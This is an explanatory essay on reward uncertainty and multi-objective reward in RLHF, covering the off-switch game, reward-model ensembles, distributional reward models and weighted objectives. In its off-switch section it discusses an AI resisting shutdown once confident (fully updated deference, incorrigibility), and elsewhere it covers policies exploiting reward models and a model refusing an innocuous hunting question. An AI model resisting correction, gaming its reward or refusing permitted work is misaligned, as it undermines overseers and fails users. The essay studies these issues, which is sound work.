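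The plain and jokey responses get the same score whether the developer collects ratings or comparisons. Both have an average rating of 5. For comparisons, suppose annotators agree on the value of each rival response, and these values are spread evenly from 0 to 10. All annotators prefer the plain response to the worse half of its rivals. Half the annotators prefer the jokey response to every rival, and the rest prefer it to none. Both responses win 50% of their comparisons, so they have the same Borda count and therefore the same reward.

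A thousand more labels would show what people think of the poem, but people would still be just as divided over the jokey response. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the poem epistemic, because it comes from a lack of knowledge. They call the spread of opinion about the joke aleatoric, because it would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. A different kind of data could still reduce it. If the developer recorded which users like jokes, or had the chatbot ask them, the score for a particular user might be clear.

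### When it pays to ask first

A system that can't learn anything more about its reward can ignore epistemic uncertainty. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) points out that such a system behaves exactly the same way if we replace all the rewards it considers possible with their average. This is no longer true once the system can ask someone about its reward.

Suppose an assistant finds an appointment in a user's calendar that she probably no longer wants. Deleting it gains 1 if she wants it gone, which has a probability of 0.7, and loses 2 if she doesn't. The mean is

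0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.1

so an assistant that has only the mean will delete the appointment. If it can ask her first at no cost, it deletes the appointment when she says yes and otherwise does nothing, which is worth

0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

Asking is worth 0.6 more because it avoids a 30% chance of losing 2. If the deletion were certain to be worth 0.1, asking would gain nothing. The score is 0.1 in both cases, but the assistant needs to ask only in the first.

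Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turn this into an argument about control. In their off-switch game, a robot can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce its plan and wait, which gives a person the chance to switch it off. They prove that if the person always chooses what is best for her, waiting is never worse than the other options. It is strictly better whenever the robot's beliefs allow that the action could be good or bad. The advantage of waiting is

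min( P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0] )

where U is the value of the action to the person, P is a probability and E is an average. In the calendar example, this is the smaller of 0.7 and 0.6. The advantage falls to zero when the robot is certain whether the action is good. A robot that treats its reward as settled therefore gains nothing by waiting, and loses if the person might press the switch by mistake.

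An unsure robot can tolerate far more mistakes than a confident one. If the calendar's owner gave the wrong answer 10% of the time, asking would still be worth 0.57. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses a more confident assistant, which is considering a hotel booking worth anything from −10 to 90 to its owner, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the assistant misheard more than about 1.2% of her answers, it would do better to book without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find that too much uncertainty makes a system less useful, so developers can't solve this by making it as unsure as possible.

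The person may also lack information that the system has. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) imagine an assistant that has code for deleting files. The assistant can tell whether the code is for the old or the new version of the user's operating system, but only the user knows which version she has. New code crashes the old system, while old code merely fails on the new one. With the paper's payoffs, the assistant averages 1 if it always asks for approval, and 1.75 if it runs old code without asking and asks only about new code. So even if the assistant has the same goals as the user and she makes no mistakes, it may do better by sometimes acting without her approval.

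The main objection to the off-switch argument is that the system defers only while it is uncertain. Once it has learned all it can from watching people, it has no further reason to defer to them. If it foresees this, it may resist being switched off now so that it can act on what it learns later. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation, which is that a system with other sources of information may have a reason to disable its switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself.

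This would do little harm if the system ended up with the right reward. But Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that programming errors in the set of rewards a system considers can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. If that set leaves out what people want, more evidence can make the system confident in the wrong reward. Defenders reply, correctly, that every approach needs a sound way of learning what people value, but an off switch is most useful when that learning has gone wrong.

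The game also concerns idealised agents. Neth notes that nothing in the design of current language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected value. The argument gives developers a reason to preserve uncertainty, but it isn't a prediction of how a chatbot would behave.

### Using several reward models

Developers have a more immediate reason to care about epistemic uncertainty, because training makes the policy's responses less like those the annotators judged. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) warns that the policy may then move towards responses whose high scores are unreliable. The reward keeps rising while the responses stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

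One remedy is an ensemble, a group of reward models trained on the same comparisons but with different random starting points. The models should roughly agree where the data determine the score, but may disagree about something unfamiliar, such as the poem. The developer can use the models' average score, their lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested such rules with a much larger "gold" reward model in place of people, both to label the comparisons and to serve as the measure of real quality. When the developer picked the best of several responses, cautious scoring eliminated over-optimisation and improved results by up to 70%. In policy training, cautious scoring usually did better than a single reward model, but it eliminated over-optimisation only when combined with a suitable KL penalty.

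Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who can replace the ensemble's scores with a less favorable distribution, but pays a penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty is β times the KL divergence between the two distributions. The resulting cautious score is

r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−r / β))

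For simplicity, the formula uses the same β as policy training. When β is very large, it gives the mean score, and when β is close to zero, it gives the lowest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, it gives exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Suppose seven of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other three score it −2, the same odds as in the calendar example. The average score is 0.1.

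| β | Exact formula | Mean − variance / 2β |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 1 | −0.91 | −0.95 |
| 0.1 | −1.88 | −10.40 |

In the last row, the bell-curve version is far lower than any of the ten scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as a default, because a small ensemble gives a poor estimate of any finer detail in the distribution. Even its estimate of the variance is typically off by about 71% with five models. Their paper is purely theoretical.

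A second derivation in the same paper averages over the unknown reward without an adversary, and its formula raises the scores of uncertain responses. The reason to lower them instead is not mathematical necessity but that training tends to find and exploit the reward model's mistakes.

Ensembles fail when their members make the same mistakes. If all ten models in an ensemble have learned to overrate long answers, they will all overrate a padded one, and their agreement will look like certainty. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles whose members were pretrained separately worked better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Both beat a single reward model, but policies could still exploit them in some ways because every member had similar errors. Consistent with this finding, *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*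 (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors cancel out, but the trained policy approaches the one that best fits the members' shared bias.

An ensemble isn't designed to detect divisive responses, either. Ten models trained on the same pooled votes can all learn that the jokey response wins half its comparisons, and all give it a 5. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) therefore measures the two kinds of uncertainty separately. Its method uses disagreement within an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty and variation between annotators to measure aleatoric uncertainty, then uses both to adjust the weight of the reward. The method reduced reward hacking by up to 93.6% compared with nine other methods, but the tests used simple decision and movement tasks, not language models.

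### Predicting a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues designed distributional preference learning for cases like the jokey response. The reward model predicts the range of scores a response might get depending on hidden context, such as which annotator judges it. The width of that range doesn't measure uncertainty from a lack of data, so it wouldn't necessarily be large for the poem.

In the mean-and-variance version, the reward model gives each response a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If annotators chose A over B, the loss is

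L = −log Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

where Φ turns a number into the share of a standard bell curve that lies below it. If the means are 3 points apart and the square root is 1, the model predicts that 99.9% of people will prefer A. If the square root is 10, it predicts 62%. A large σ therefore fits a response like the jokey one, which wins about half its comparisons whatever the rival. The plain response wins all its comparisons with worse rivals and none with better ones, which calls for a small σ.

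The categorical version gives each response a probability for every score on an evenly spaced scale. Its loss is

L = −log Σᵢ Σⱼ p(uᵢ | A) · p(uⱼ | B) · w(uᵢ, uⱼ)

where w is 1 if uᵢ is greater than uⱼ, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The double sum is the chance that a score drawn for A beats one drawn for B. This version can put half the probability on 0 and half on 10, while a bell curve with the same mean would peak at 5, a score nobody gave.

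Siththaranjan and colleagues also define a measure of how much the responses themselves explain:

r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response)

An r² of 1 means that hidden context has no effect, and 1 − r² is the share of the variation it causes. In tests on HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that mixes helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the mean-and-variance model had an r² of 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels and 0.53 on both together. The categorical model had 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both models detected the additional hidden context in the merged data, although neither was given the standard used for each label.

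They then tested the reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. Each jailbreak came with a safe response and a harmful one. The second measure is how often a model agreed with annotators about which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Preferred the harmful response | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, helpfulness labels only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
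| Standard, harmlessness labels only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard, both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by the mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, scored by a low quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by the mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by a low quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Predicting a spread didn't help by itself. When the researchers scored responses by the mean, both new models chose the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The improvement came from risk-averse scoring, which used the 1% quantile, the score that a response should fall below only 1% of the time. A harmful answer to a jailbreak often scores well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, so its spread is wide and its 1% quantile is low. With risk-averse scoring, the categorical model chose the harmful response 13.4% of the time, and its helpfulness accuracy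 was two points lower than the standard model's.

Low-quantile scoring also penalises harmless responses that divide people. If 98% of annotators love a response and 2% hate it, its 1% quantile is lower than that of a response everyone finds mediocre. On divisive topics, a small minority could in effect veto an answer, and a test of helpfulness on ordinary prompts can't show whether that trade-off is acceptable.

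Risk aversion can also discourage an assistant from asking. Neth warns that agents that give extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it might mislead them. Suppose the calendar's owner would mistakenly approve 5% of the deletions she doesn't want. Asking then has a 1.5% chance of losing 2. An assistant that judged its options by their 1% quantile would do nothing, although asking is worth far more on average.

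### Does the predicted spread match real disagreement?

HH-RLHF merges two known standards. Zhang and colleagues found that disagreement between individual annotators, as in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, is harder to detect. They improved the mean-and-variance model by training it on every annotator's label, including ties and whether a preference was slight or strong. They also accounted for people's tendency to rate similar responses alike. A second model predicted how many annotators would give a response each score from 1 to 5.

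The models had to pick out pairs on which annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions. Standard reward models had scored slightly below 0.5 on AUROC, where 0.5 is the level of guessing. The best distributional models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 better than standard models trained on the same data. But a score of 0.648 means that the model rates a random contested pair as more divisive than a random uncontested pair only about 65% of the time. Training with the original loss from Siththaranjan and colleagues gave 0.549 and 0.573, and made the model much worse at predicting which response annotators preferred.

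Even a weak detector can help find problems. Zhang and colleagues used theirs to rank the prompts in WildBench, a benchmark on which a language model judges the answers, and read the 50 it rated most divisive. In 21 of them, the disagreement was over whether to comply or refuse, and in all 21 the judge preferred the response that complied. Developers can use such a ranking to remove or rewrite divisive test questions without retraining anything.

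The spread is hard to learn partly because comparisons don't fully determine it. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (May 2026), Fang, Han and colleagues proved that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same positive number, leaves all predicted votes unchanged. A 60–40 vote fits a gap of 0.25 between means with a combined spread of 1 as well as it fits a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10. If a prompt has only two responses, the votes can't show which one is divisive, because the formula uses only the sum of their variances.

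This ambiguity doesn't affect the jailbreak results, because changing the scale doesn't change which of two responses has the higher low quantile. But it does matter to a developer who looks for divisive prompts by comparing spreads. Annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, so their votes don't tie the scale for one prompt to the scale for another. The developer has to assume that the reward model learned a common scale anyway.

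Fang and colleagues' remedy is to add two anchor labels, which record whether a response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high bar. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two bars, and z₁ and z₂ the points on a standard bell curve that correspond to the shares of judgments above each bar. Then

σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + σ · z₁

Suppose the bars are at 0 and 1. If 84% of judgments put a response above the low bar and 50% put it above the high bar, both μ and σ are 1. If those shares are 69% and 50% instead, μ is still 1 but σ is 2.

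Reward models became more accurate with anchors. On RewardBench, a test of reward models, a small model trained on MultiPref picked the better response 73.2% of the time with an ordinary bell-curve reward and 80.4% with anchors from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. On a second benchmark, the anchored model scored 58.2% and a standard reward model scored 59.3%. All the anchors came from an existing reward model or a language-model judge, so part of the gain may come from that model's ability to identify good responses rather than from a better estimate of human disagreement.

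*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, September 2026) presents a reward model that doesn't assume scores follow a bell curve. Using a technique best known from image generators, the model starts with random noise and removes it step by step until a score remains. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores, which can cluster around several values.

They compared these samples with the repeated human ratings in HelpSteer2. For helpfulness, the diffusion model's predicted distributions were closer on average to the human ones than a baseline that predicted the same overall distribution for every response (a distance of 0.80 against 1.03). For correctness, the model did better than the baseline on this measure but slightly worse on two others. It predicted several peaks for 38% of responses whose helpfulness ratings differed by at most one point, and for 63% of responses with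 both low and high ratings. So it predicts several peaks more often when raters disagree, but it is often wrong about a particular response. Some of the gaps between human ratings are probably also due to chance, since each response has only a few ratings.

The spread also helped identify which decisions to trust. When Wang and colleagues discarded the 30% of decisions about which the model was least certain, accuracy on the rest rose by an average of 2.8 points in tests of correctness and by 4.6 to 7.3 points on a preference benchmark. However, a standard reward model could also skip decisions where the scores are close, so the spread may not be necessary. When the model had to choose every time, subtracting 0.4 standard deviations from the mean raised accuracy only from 57.64% to 57.80% with 32 candidates.

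### Did the trained policies improve?

The jailbreak and contested-pair experiments tested only reward models, so they don't show how a policy trained on those rewards would behave. Fang and colleagues did train a policy, a Llama model with about a billion parameters, and scored its answers with a larger gold reward model. The plain bell-curve reward was no better than a standard one at choosing among finished responses, and during training the policy soon learned to exploit it. A standard reward trained on majority votes failed in the same way. With anchors, the policy's gold score stayed high throughout training. Selecting responses by lower quantiles also gave better results than selecting by higher ones, which is direct evidence that penalising the spread can help.

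Wang and colleagues trained three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, each with a different reward.

| Training reward | Arena-Hard v2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1.0 | 59.4 |
| Standard, several attributes (ArmoRM) | 1.0 | 71.5 |
| Standard, one score (FsfairX) | 1.3 | 73.6 |
| Diffusion | 2.0 | 74.8 |

The diffusion reward gave the best policy, but only by a small margin over the better standard reward. The researchers say that averaging the sampled scores into one number suits standard RLHF. If they did that here, the policy improved because the average was more accurate, and the spread of scores played no direct part in its training. Better data may matter more than a spread. Across their reward-model benchmarks, the diffusion model averaged 66.2%, while Skywork-Reward-V2, a model of similar size that gives one score, averaged 76.9%.

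Fang and colleagues' gold reward model also gives each response a single score. It could give both the plain response and the jokey one a 5, so a higher gold score doesn't show that a policy has learned to treat them differently.

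## If a system must choose anyway, why is one number not enough?

A chatbot that gets the ibuprofen question has to send some response, and in effect it ranks the one it sends first. Anyone can turn a ranking into numbers by giving the top response 3, the next 2 and the last 1. Defenders of scalar reward conclude that a system that refuses to use one number still trades safety against usefulness, but leaves the trade-off unstated.

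### The case for one number

In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton made the general claim, called the reward hypothesis, that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of one number. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley recall in *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* that after they gave a talk in 2015, Sutton said that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

A simple proof by Skalse and Abate supports this view. It shows that a scalar reward can make any policy the best, provided the policy always does the same thing in the same state. The proof assigns a reward of 0 to each action the policy would take and −1 to every other action. The policy then earns a total of 0, and no other policy can earn more.

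In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) make the bolder claim that maximising a reward in a rich enough environment could produce intelligence and all its associated abilities. For example, a squirrel that minimises its hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead would-be thieves. The game-playing system AlphaZero learned openings, tactics and when to play safe from a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. Silver and colleagues add that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives.

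*Reward is enough* (Silver and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes its claim from the reward hypothesis, and the claim gives that hypothesis little support. The paper suggests that almost any reward might produce intelligent abilities, even +1 for each round pebble collected, because collecting pebbles on a large enough scale takes tools, technology and other people's help. But if many different rewards produce similar abilities, those abilities are no evidence that a reward has captured what people want. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) compares the pebble collector to a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system enslaves humanity to make more paperclips.

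Vamplew and colleagues also make a weaker argument from biology that one number isn't enough, since food is worth more to a hungry animal and water to a thirsty one. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) points out that a single reward can allow for these changing weights if the description of the current state includes whatever changes them, such as how hungry the animal is.

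### When the reward hypothesis holds

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out what the hypothesis requires. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between histories, or between lotteries over histories. A history is everything a system observes and does. If these preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and the reward for each step can be the amount by which that step changes the utility. One of the axioms, continuity, rules out strict priorities. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, so a system that maximises its expected total reward is pursuing the goal.

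A reward defined this way may depend on everything that has happened so far, which could take more memory than a system has. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, needs a fifth axiom called temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on t. The utility of t followed by history h is then

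u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

Adding the same first step to two continuations can therefore weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. Bowling and colleagues prove that a Markov reward can represent the preferences if and only if all five axioms hold.

### A goal that no Markov reward can express

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example that breaks the fifth axiom. It has two states and two actions, and the task is to use each action exactly once.

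A chatbot could face the same task. Suppose it sends two messages about ibuprofen, and the ulcer warning should appear in exactly one of them, because omitting it is dangerous and repeating it is annoying. Each message's reward depends only on whether it is first or second and whether it contains the warning. The first message earns a with the warning and a′ without it, and the second earns b with the warning and b′ without it.

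| Conversation | Total reward | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|
| Warning in the first message only | a + b′ | Yes |
| Warning in the second message only | a′ + b | Yes |
| Warning in both | a + b | No |
| No warning | a′ + b′ | No |

The totals for the two acceptable conversations add up to a + a′ + b + b′, and so do the totals for the two unacceptable ones. No choice of the four numbers can therefore make both acceptable conversations score higher than both unacceptable ones. It would be easy to reward just one acceptable conversation, by giving 0 to its messages and −1 to any others.

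A Markov reward can only partly capture a looser rule, that the warning must appear at least once. Giving one point per warning scores all three acceptable conversations above the one with no warning, but it also rewards two warnings more than one. No Markov reward can score the three acceptable conversations equally and the fourth lower.

Such cases also arise when the acceptable behaviours are chosen at random. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable behaviours in small simulated environments, and under nearly all the conditions they tried, some sets had no Markov reward that fitted them. They also provide an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward whenever one exists.

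The usual remedy is to include in the state whether the chatbot has already given the warning. A reward model that reads the whole conversation already has that information, so the example is a greater concern for agents that earn a separate reward at each step than for a chatbot that gets one score for the whole conversation. The example shows that the number must depend on enough of the history, but it doesn't settle whether one number would then be enough.

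### Ranking imperfect behaviour

The construction with 0 and −1 also has a more practical weakness, which is that it penalizes all failures equally. Suppose a developer wants the chatbot always to give response B, which advises against combining the drug with wine. One policy gives B 90% of the time and otherwise gives a clumsily worded version. Another gives B 95% of the time and otherwise tells the user that any dose is fine. Their average rewards are −0.10 and −0.05, so training favors the dangerous policy. This matters because training rarely reaches the best policy.

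The developer could set the penalty at 1 for clumsy wording and 100 for dangerous advice, which changes the averages to −0.10 and −5. This is a better reward, and it is still a scalar. But the developer must now decide how bad each kind of failure is compared with the others, which is much harder than naming the ideal answer. With several objectives, Skalse and Abate's theorem also limits the developer to a linear weighting.

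### What a forced choice doesn't show

The opening argument treats a choice as evidence of a ranking, but one choice shows only which option came first. Several choices may not fit any single ranking, as with the three annotators whose majority preferences formed a cycle or the developer who allowed some slack on safety.

A single number also requires completeness, the axiom that any two outcomes can be compared. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan point out in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that this axiom rules out the view, common in ethics, that values such as happiness and justice may have no common measure. People can choose between such values when they have to, but their choice doesn't make the values comparable.

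Incomparability differs from a tie. A person who likes apples and bananas equally will take the apple if it comes with a small coin. A person who can't say whether a career in medicine would be better than one in music may still be unable to say after the medical salary rises slightly. Equal scores fit the first person but not the second, because a small bonus always breaks a tie between two numbers. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan don't see this as a reason to abandon rewards, but they ask designers to know which assumptions they accept when they write one down.

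### Choosing with a number and storing only a number

Much of the dispute depends on when the objectives become a single number. In conventional training, someone combines them before the system receives any reward. In the alternative that Vamplew and colleagues recommend, the system receives a vector reward, with a separate entry for each objective, and combines the entries itself when it has to act. Both systems end up with one number per option and pick the highest. Having to choose is therefore a good reason to compute a number at the moment of choice, but not a reason to discard the separate entries.

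Suppose two developers use the grader that gave response A 0.95 for safety and 9 for usefulness, and gave response B 0.98 and 6. Both developers multiply the safety score by 50 and add the usefulness score. A totals 56.5 and B totals 55.0, so both chatbots give A. The first developer keeps the separate scores and the weight, while the second keeps only the totals.

After reports of stomach bleeding, both developers want to raise the safety weight to 150. The first recalculates, gets 151.5 for A and 153 for B, and switches to B. The second has only the totals, and A's 56.5 could also have come from a safety score of 0.99 and a usefulness of 7, in which case the new weight would raise A to 155.5, ahead of B. The second developer therefore has to score the responses again and retrain the chatbot. Abel and Ho (2026) make the general point in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of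 7 gets its meaning only from the preferences it stands for.

**Asking for clarification.** If the right weight depends on the user, and 50 and 150 are equally likely, the average weight is 100 and A and B both score 104. A system that has only these totals will treat the choice as unimportant, but the separate scores show that A is better by 1.5 points for one kind of user and B by 1.5 for the other. Asking about ulcers first would raise the average score to 104.75. A policy trained on single rewards can still learn to ask if graders gave high scores to questions in similar cases, but the tied totals don't indicate that asking would help.

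Vamplew and colleagues imagine a parrot getting loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can detect that the trade-off people would want is uncertain, it can call someone or shut down safely.

To explain a decision, the first developer can say that A gives up 0.03 of safety for 3 points of usefulness, while the second can say only that A scored higher. A chatbot trained on the totals could write a fluent explanation of its answer, but nobody could check that explanation against the scores that shaped its training.

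**Auditing whose view prevailed.** An auditor of the original 60–40 vote would want to know whether most of the 40 had a history of ulcers. The auditor could find out from a file with the annotators' medical histories, but not from the reward gap or from separate scores for safety and usefulness, which don't record who held which view.

Defenders of scalar reward can reply that a developer can save every label and still train on one number. That is a good answer to the complaint about audits, and it also lets the developer change the trade-off later, though they would have to retrain the model. But the saved labels don't help a chatbot talking to a user whose needs are unclear, unless the developer also gives the chatbot access to the separate scores.

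### Tasks that lose little

A single number loses the least when there is one settled standard that nobody will need to revisit. AlphaZero's reward doesn't depend on the margin of victory, which is right for Go because a narrow win counts as much as a large one. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a game like Go may have one clearly defined objective.

Questions with checkable answers are similar, even when training adds a secondary aim. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains agents to search for answers. The reward is an accuracy score between 0 and 1, plus a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in retrieving information. The cap ensures that a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. But the bonus can still outweigh smaller differences in accuracy. For example, an answer with an accuracy of 0.5 and the full bonus gets 0.75, more than one with an accuracy of 0.7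 and no bonus.

A single number also loses little when judgments are nearly unanimous, if the few dissenting votes are slips, the kind of error that the Bradley–Terry model assumes. If 99 of 100 annotators choose the same response and the other pressed the wrong button, there is no minority view to audit. But the vote would look the same if the dissenter were the only pharmacist in the group and disagreed because of that expertise.

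## Does it help to keep a separate reward for each objective?

AlphaZero had one objective, but a chatbot usually has several, such as being helpful and being safe. A vector reward gives each objective its own score. Training still has to make some responses more likely than others, and whether the separate scores help depends largely on how training uses them.

### A compromise that no weighting selects

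Suppose a grader scores three responses to the sedative prompt on a scale from 0 to 10. The blunt answer states the maximum dose to anyone who asks, the refusal says nothing useful, and the cautious answer explains in general terms how doctors set a dose.

| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Total, weights 0.7 and 0.3 | Total, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Total, weights 0.3 and 0.7 | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
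| Blunt answer | 10 | 0 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 0 |
| Cautious answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

All three responses are on the Pareto front, because switching from one to another improves one objective only by worsening the other. The usual way to choose among them is linear weighting. If helpfulness has weight w and safety has weight 1 − w, the blunt answer totals 10w, the refusal 10(1 − w) and the cautious answer 4. At least one of 10w and 10(1 − w) is always 5 or more, so no weighting selects the cautious answer, even though its worst score is higher than that of either alternative.

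A small change in the weights can also replace one extreme response with another. Lowering w from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the best response from the blunt answer to the refusal, and no value of w makes the cautious answer best. If the cautious answer had scored 6 on both objectives, it would have been the best choice for any w between 0.4 and 0.6. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) explains that training with positive weights finds only "supported" points of the front, those that some weighting ranks first. It also cites a 1997 result that evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points. *SURF* (2026) therefore adjusts the weights to cover the front more evenly.

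As in the earlier coin-toss example, a policy that picks at random between the blunt answer and the refusal averages 5 on both objectives, higher than the cautious answer's 4. But each of its responses scores zero on one objective, so half the users get a dose they might misuse and the other half get no help. Rewarding each response by its lower score would select the cautious answer, but the developer can only do this with separate scores.

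### Covering many weightings

The simplest way to train on several objectives is to weight each objective's score, add up the results and run ordinary reward training. Each new weighting needs its own training run and its own copy of the model.

Merging reduces the number of training runs to one per objective. Rewarded Soups trains a separate model on each reward, then averages the models' parameters. For a 70–30 balance of helpfulness and safety, it multiplies each parameter of the helpful model by 0.7 and the matching parameter of the safe model by 0.3, then adds the results. This assumes that parameters partway between two models produce behaviour partway between theirs. Bone Soups instead trains each model on an uneven mixture of the rewards, such as 70–30, and corrects for the mixing when it merges the models. Another option is to keep the models separate and average their predictions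 for each token, but then every model has to run whenever a user asks something.

A steered policy is a single model that takes the weight of each objective from its prompt. Lee and colleagues put an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" before each question. During training, their method, MAESTRO, samples a weighting, writes it into the prompt, and scores the response with the same weights. It gradually shifts the sampling towards the weightings on which the current policy performs worst. This matters because the difficult weightings vary with the objectives. Sampling mostly balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humor and helpfulness it produced a policy with hardly any range of trade-offs.

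The comparison used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-related questions. It included Rewards-in-Context, which also uses one model but learns by imitating examples whose prompts include target scores. Hypervolume is the area of score combinations that the policy's results match or beat.

| Method | GPU hours | Hypervolume | Weighted reward where the policy did worst |
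|---|---|---|---|
| One run for each of 11 weightings | 101.9 | not reported | not reported |
| Rewarded Soups | 18.5 | 8.79 | 0.29 |
| Bone Soups | at least 18.8 | 9.48 | 0.41 |
| Rewards-in-Context | 20.1 | 6.60 | 0.02 |
| MAESTRO | 9.0 | 10.59 | 0.76 |

MAESTRO used the least compute and scored best on these measures, and in the plotted results it matched or exceeded the separate runs. The weights clearly changed what the model wrote. When asked which animals someone could hunt for fun, it gave a plain list if all the weight was on helpfulness. With equal weights, it added advice about local laws and licences. With all the weight on harmlessness, it refused to answer, although the question is innocuous.

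The researchers ran these tests on their own method, using an old model and small reward models. To check whether the policies had merely learned the quirks of the original reward models, they scored the same responses with different ones. MAESTRO stayed ahead, while Rewards-in-Context's performance collapsed.

Training a few policies may be an efficient alternative to steering one model. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio, chosen so that at least one policy suits each weighting of the objectives reasonably well.

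### When training improves one objective and damages another

Even with fixed weights, training can raise the total while one of its parts falls. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a rule for when this happens. After a small training step, the change in objective m is approximately proportional to

Σ λⱼ · Cov(rₘ, rⱼ)

where λⱼ is the weight of objective j and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when two scores tend to rise together across the model's responses and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The sum includes the objective's covariance with itself, which is never negative. Suppose that for accuracy this is 0.20, but accuracy has a covariance of −0.15 with brevity and −0.10 with clarity. With equal weights the sum is negative, so training lowers accuracy even though accuracy is part of the reward.

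In one study, researchers trained small models to solve maths problems accurately, clearly and concisely, and compared their own method of combining these objectives with nine existing ones. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell substantially from its peak while another objective improved. Qwen2.5-1.5B reached a final accuracy of 53.5% when trained on accuracy alone and 35.9% when trained on all three objectives with equal weights. In a summarising task, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four. Their faithfulness score rose, presumably because a four-token summary has little room for false statements, but their coverage of the source fell from 0.241 to 0.054.

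The model mattered more than the method. Eighteen of the 19 failures were on two versions of Qwen2.5, while on Qwen3-1.7B only plain linear weighting failed. The covariance rule explains only part of the problem. In the maths runs, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. The rule predicts only the next small step, and Lu and Jiang suggest that the rest depends on how easily a model can reach good answers.

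Another approach changes the direction of each training step. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, February 2026) introduced RACO, which trains the policy directly on a separate set of comparisons for each objective, without a reward model. Each set gives a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters improves that objective fastest.

Suppose a model has only two parameters. Helpfulness improves fastest if they change by (3, 0), and safety improves fastest if they change by (−1, 1). Multiplying a step's entries by the matching entries in an objective's pair and adding the results gives the step's effect on that objective.

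| Step | Change in parameters | Effect on helpfulness | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | (1, 0.5) | 3.00 | −0.50 |
| Corrected | (0.68, 0.82) | 2.05 | 0.13 |

The weighted-average step makes the model less safe, but a modest correction improves both objectives. RACO searches within a set distance of the weighted average for the correction that most helps whichever objective gains least. It also caps each objective's share of the correction at the weight the user gave that objective. Without this cap, the correction sometimes shifted too far towards the objective the user cared about less.

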